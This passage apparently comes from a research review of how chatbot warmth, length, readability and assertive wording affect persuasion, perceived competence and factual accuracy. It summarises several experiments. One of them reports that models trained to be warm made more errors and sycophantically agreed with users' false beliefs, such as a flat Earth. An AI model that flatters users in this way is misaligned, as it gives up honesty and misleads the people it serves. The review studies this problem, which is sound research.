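| Neutral, general | 97.5 | 26.4 | 4.24 | 11.5 |
| Neutral, personal | 118.5 | 39.6 | 4.73 | 4.4 |
| Warm, general | 97.6 | 33.9 | 5.37 | 4.0 |
| Warm, personal | 118.8 | 44.3 | 5.46 | 8.2 |

The assistant with neither warmth nor personal context was the most persuasive. Without personal context, warmth reduced the drop in participants' confidence by 7.7 points after adjustment for their characteristics. With personal context, warmth seemed to increase the drop by 4.0 points, but that difference was not significant. Averaged over both cases, warmth had no detectable effect.

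Length can't explain the effect of warmth, because warmth did not change length (p = 0.80). In the formula, a is about zero for length, so the value of b doesn't matter. Adding length to the statistical model left the standardised effect of warmth at −0.150. But since the total lengths were about equal, if the greeting took a few words, the rest of the warm answer must have been a few words shorter.

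Personal context, by contrast, added 21 words. Its effect was −0.148, but shrank to −0.096 and was no longer significant once the model included length. Length alone does not explain the whole pattern well, though, because the same 21 extra words went with less persuasion from the neutral assistant but not from the warm one.

We can learn little from these results about how people rate responses, because the outcome was a change of mind about the experts. Participants' ratings of two kinds of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between versions, and neither did their decisions. With each version, 54 to 60 per cent of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. The effects on confidence were also smaller than the study could reliably detect. The researchers calculated that it had an 80 per cent chance of finding a direct effect of 0.20, and the estimate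 for warmth was 0.15 in size.

Greetings, praise and emojis are also a superficial form of warmth. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent and that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade. A response that showed attention to the reader's worries might have a different effect.

### When readability changes with warmth

Warm answers were easier to read. Without personal context, they scored 7.5 points higher on reading ease than neutral answers, almost three times the standard deviation among participants who had the neutral version. A greeting raises the score automatically because it is a short sentence, but the bullet points with the arguments were also easier to read.

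Adding readability to the model reduced the estimated effect of warmth on persuasion from −0.150 (p = 0.031) to −0.096 (p = 0.263). The estimate shrank by about a third, and its standard error grew by about a fifth, because warmth and readability were so closely correlated that the model could hardly separate their effects. The change therefore does not show that readability was the real cause, and readability itself did not significantly predict persuasion.

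Yazan and colleagues warn against treating these models as causal tests, since the manipulation changed the covariates. The warm instructions partly determine readability, so adjusting for it removes any part of the effect that works through plainer language, whether plain language is a confound or a by-product of sounding warm. The adjustment can also bias the estimate. Participants could ask extra questions, and a person who asks difficult ones may get answers that are harder to read and also be harder to persuade. Comparing warm and neutral answers of equal readability would then mean comparing different kinds of people, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

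Within each version of the assistant, neither length nor readability correlated significantly with the drop in confidence. This is only weak evidence against readability, because the test would probably have missed an effect large enough to explain the whole difference between the two general assistants. For readability to explain that difference, each point of reading ease would have to shrink the drop by about one point. Readability varied so little within a version that this would produce a correlation of only about −0.11. With roughly 100 people per version, a correlation has to reach about ±0.20 to be significant.

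Reading ease could also have a curved effect. In order of reading ease, the four versions produced drops of 11.5, 4.0, 4.4 and 8.2 points, which form a U shape. A linear adjustment would miss such a pattern, just as it would miss a preference for responses of medium length. However, many curves can fit four data points, and there is no obvious reason why the hardest and easiest answers should persuade best. Writing neutral answers at the reading level of the warm ones would be a much better test than any further adjustment.

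### Warmth and competence set separately

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied competence as well as warmth and measured how people perceived both. Their 115 participants, 21 years old on average, had more than 2,000 exchanges with a Gemini 2.0 chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

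For 58 of the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence. The instructions described warmth with words such as friendliness, kindness and sincerity, and competence with words such as intelligence, skill and confidence. Each person had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations and then answered a set of questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the average rating changed between the minimal and maximal levels.

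| Rating | Effect of more warmth | Effect of more competence |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | +2.83 | +0.86 |
| Competent | +0.40 | +2.97 |
| Human-like | +1.31 | not significant |
| Trusted | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Useful | +0.53 | +3.02 |
| Frustrating | −0.74 | −2.16 |
| Similar to the participant | +1.03 | +0.77 |
| Close to the participant | +0.76 | +0.41 |

The warmth instruction changed rated warmth much more than rated competence, and the competence instruction did the reverse, which supports treating warmth and competence as two perceptions. But chatbots instructed to be more competent also seemed warmer, and those instructed to be warmer seemed slightly more competent. If the effects of the two instructions add up, average ratings of warmth and competence correlate at about 0.47 across the nine combinations of three warmth levels and three competence levels, even though the researchers set the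 two levels independently. In a factor analysis, a correlation of this size would look like part of a general "good chatbot" factor.

A halo effect could be responsible, because the same person answered every question in one sitting. The other 57 participants provide some evidence against a strong halo. They talked to chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy, understanding the user's point of view and sharing the user's feelings. More sharing of feelings raised rated warmth by 1.31 points but had no significant effect on rated competence or trust. However, the instructions for these chatbots explicitly required relevant answers, which may have kept their competence steadier.

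The text itself could also produce the overlap. A chatbot instructed to be incompetent might give vague or dismissive answers, which readers could reasonably find cold. Response length could also contribute, because the instructions set a limit of eight sentences but responses could use fewer, and sentences vary in length. Kadambi and colleagues did not match the versions on length and report no word counts. If minimal competence and minimal warmth both led to shorter responses, some of the effects in the table could be due to length or to the missing content. Counting the words in the saved conversations would at least show how much the versions differed in length.

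The researchers also suggest that friendliness without competence made a chatbot seem less human and more frustrating. But they found no significant interaction between warmth and competence for either rating, so their data don't establish that warmth makes these ratings worse when competence is low.

### Models trained to be warm

Making a model's responses warmer can also change whether they are true. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to write more warmly and then checked their answers. They define warmth as how much a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, with trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability as its signs. This definition combines friendliness with part of what Koch and colleagues measured separately as morality.

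To prepare the training data, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style, with empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. They told it to preserve the meaning and the facts, and they checked a random sample of 50. They measured the warmth of the result with Cheng and colleagues' GPT-2 method. Human raters also found the trained models' responses warmer than the originals.

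The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions.

| Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

Across models and tasks, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 points. The rise was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth may be flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warmth-trained one offers sympathy and agrees.

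Ibrahim and colleagues checked for length. Warm responses averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and longer responses contained slightly fewer errors, by 0.32 points for every 100 characters. The 143-character difference should therefore account for about 0.46 points of the effect of warmth. Adjusting for length reduced the effect by about that much, to 6.99 points.

Total length may understate the loss of useful content, because part of a warm response is reassurance. But even if reassurance made up half of the 734 characters, the remaining text would be 510 characters shorter than the original, which at the same rate accounts for only 1.6 points. Warmth training changed both length and tone, so the adjustment cannot fully separate their effects. Still, the effect of length would have to be several times larger than estimated to explain the errors.

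The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which they describe as direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the originals to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was significant in 79 per cent of conditions. Fine-tuning alone therefore did not explain the warm models' extra errors, and a concise style did not cause a similar loss of accuracy. The warm and cold texts may still have differed in more than warmth. For instance, the warm style included validation, and a model that learns to validate feelings may also validate beliefs.

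Warmth and accuracy are separate properties, but making these models warmer also made them less accurate. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and only the smallest did worse, on the knowledge test. The training apparently left most of their ability intact but made their answers in conversation less reliable. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warmer has this effect, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

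Accuracy is also different from perceived competence. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, warmer chatbots seemed slightly more competent, so a model could become warmer and seem more capable while making more errors. In the *Nature* study, instructing a model to be warm also tended to increase errors, though less consistently than training did. Researchers who use instructions to create warm responses therefore need to check accuracy as well as length.

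### Confident wording and missed errors

Readers often can't check facts, and an older experiment shows how tone affects their judgement when they try. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) instructed language models to write either as authorities or as if they were cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the resulting summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers carefully marked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

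Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors and fewer misrepresentations of the source material than the researchers did. The gap was 5 to 8 percentage points with cautious wording, 11 to 16 with ordinary wording and 17 to 22 with assertive wording.

Length varied here as well. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. If crowdworkers had overlooked a fixed share of errors, they would have missed fewer in cautious responses, but they would also have reported fewer there. The wording must therefore have affected their judgement. However, the researchers knew their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their markings are not strictly unbiased.

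Assertiveness therefore confounds ratings of accuracy, and it can also confound tests of warmth. A model trying to sound warm may write "you could perhaps try" instead of "do this". If readers then rate the response as less accurate, the cause may be the hedging rather than the warmth. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, and the researchers found preliminary signs that training on human preferences makes models more assertive.

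The same study contains a direct test for a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but it is no more likely than any other to contain false statements or contradict itself. Crowdworkers still marked it down for both, although they were instructed to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. They did not mark it down for repetition or refusal. A bad overall impression evidently affects ratings of qualities that take effort to check more than ratings of qualities a reader can see at once.

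### Length as a clue to the author

Length can also influence ratings by suggesting who wrote a text. *Chatbots with personality?*, a November 2026 press release from Mainz University, describes a study in which Körner, Osterholz and Egloff collected 140 self-descriptions in German from 70 people and seven language models. Ten human raters judged the writers' personalities and guessed whether each was a person or a machine. They guessed correctly 83 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for six chatbots that did the same task. The human raters said they relied mainly on the length and the stilted, technical language of the machine texts.

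The raters also gave the machine texts higher scores on every trait, especially emotional stability. These scores could reflect the texts themselves, or what the raters expected of a writer they took to be a machine. If a text's length led raters to think a machine wrote it, length could have affected the scores for several traits at once without making any text sound calmer or more agreeable.

People's accounts of their own reasons are weak evidence, though, and unlike the other experiments, this study did not set the tone of the texts. Repeating the task with human and machine texts of equal length would show how much the raters had relied on length. Telling some raters who wrote each text, and misleading others, would show whether beliefs about the author changed the personality scores they gave.
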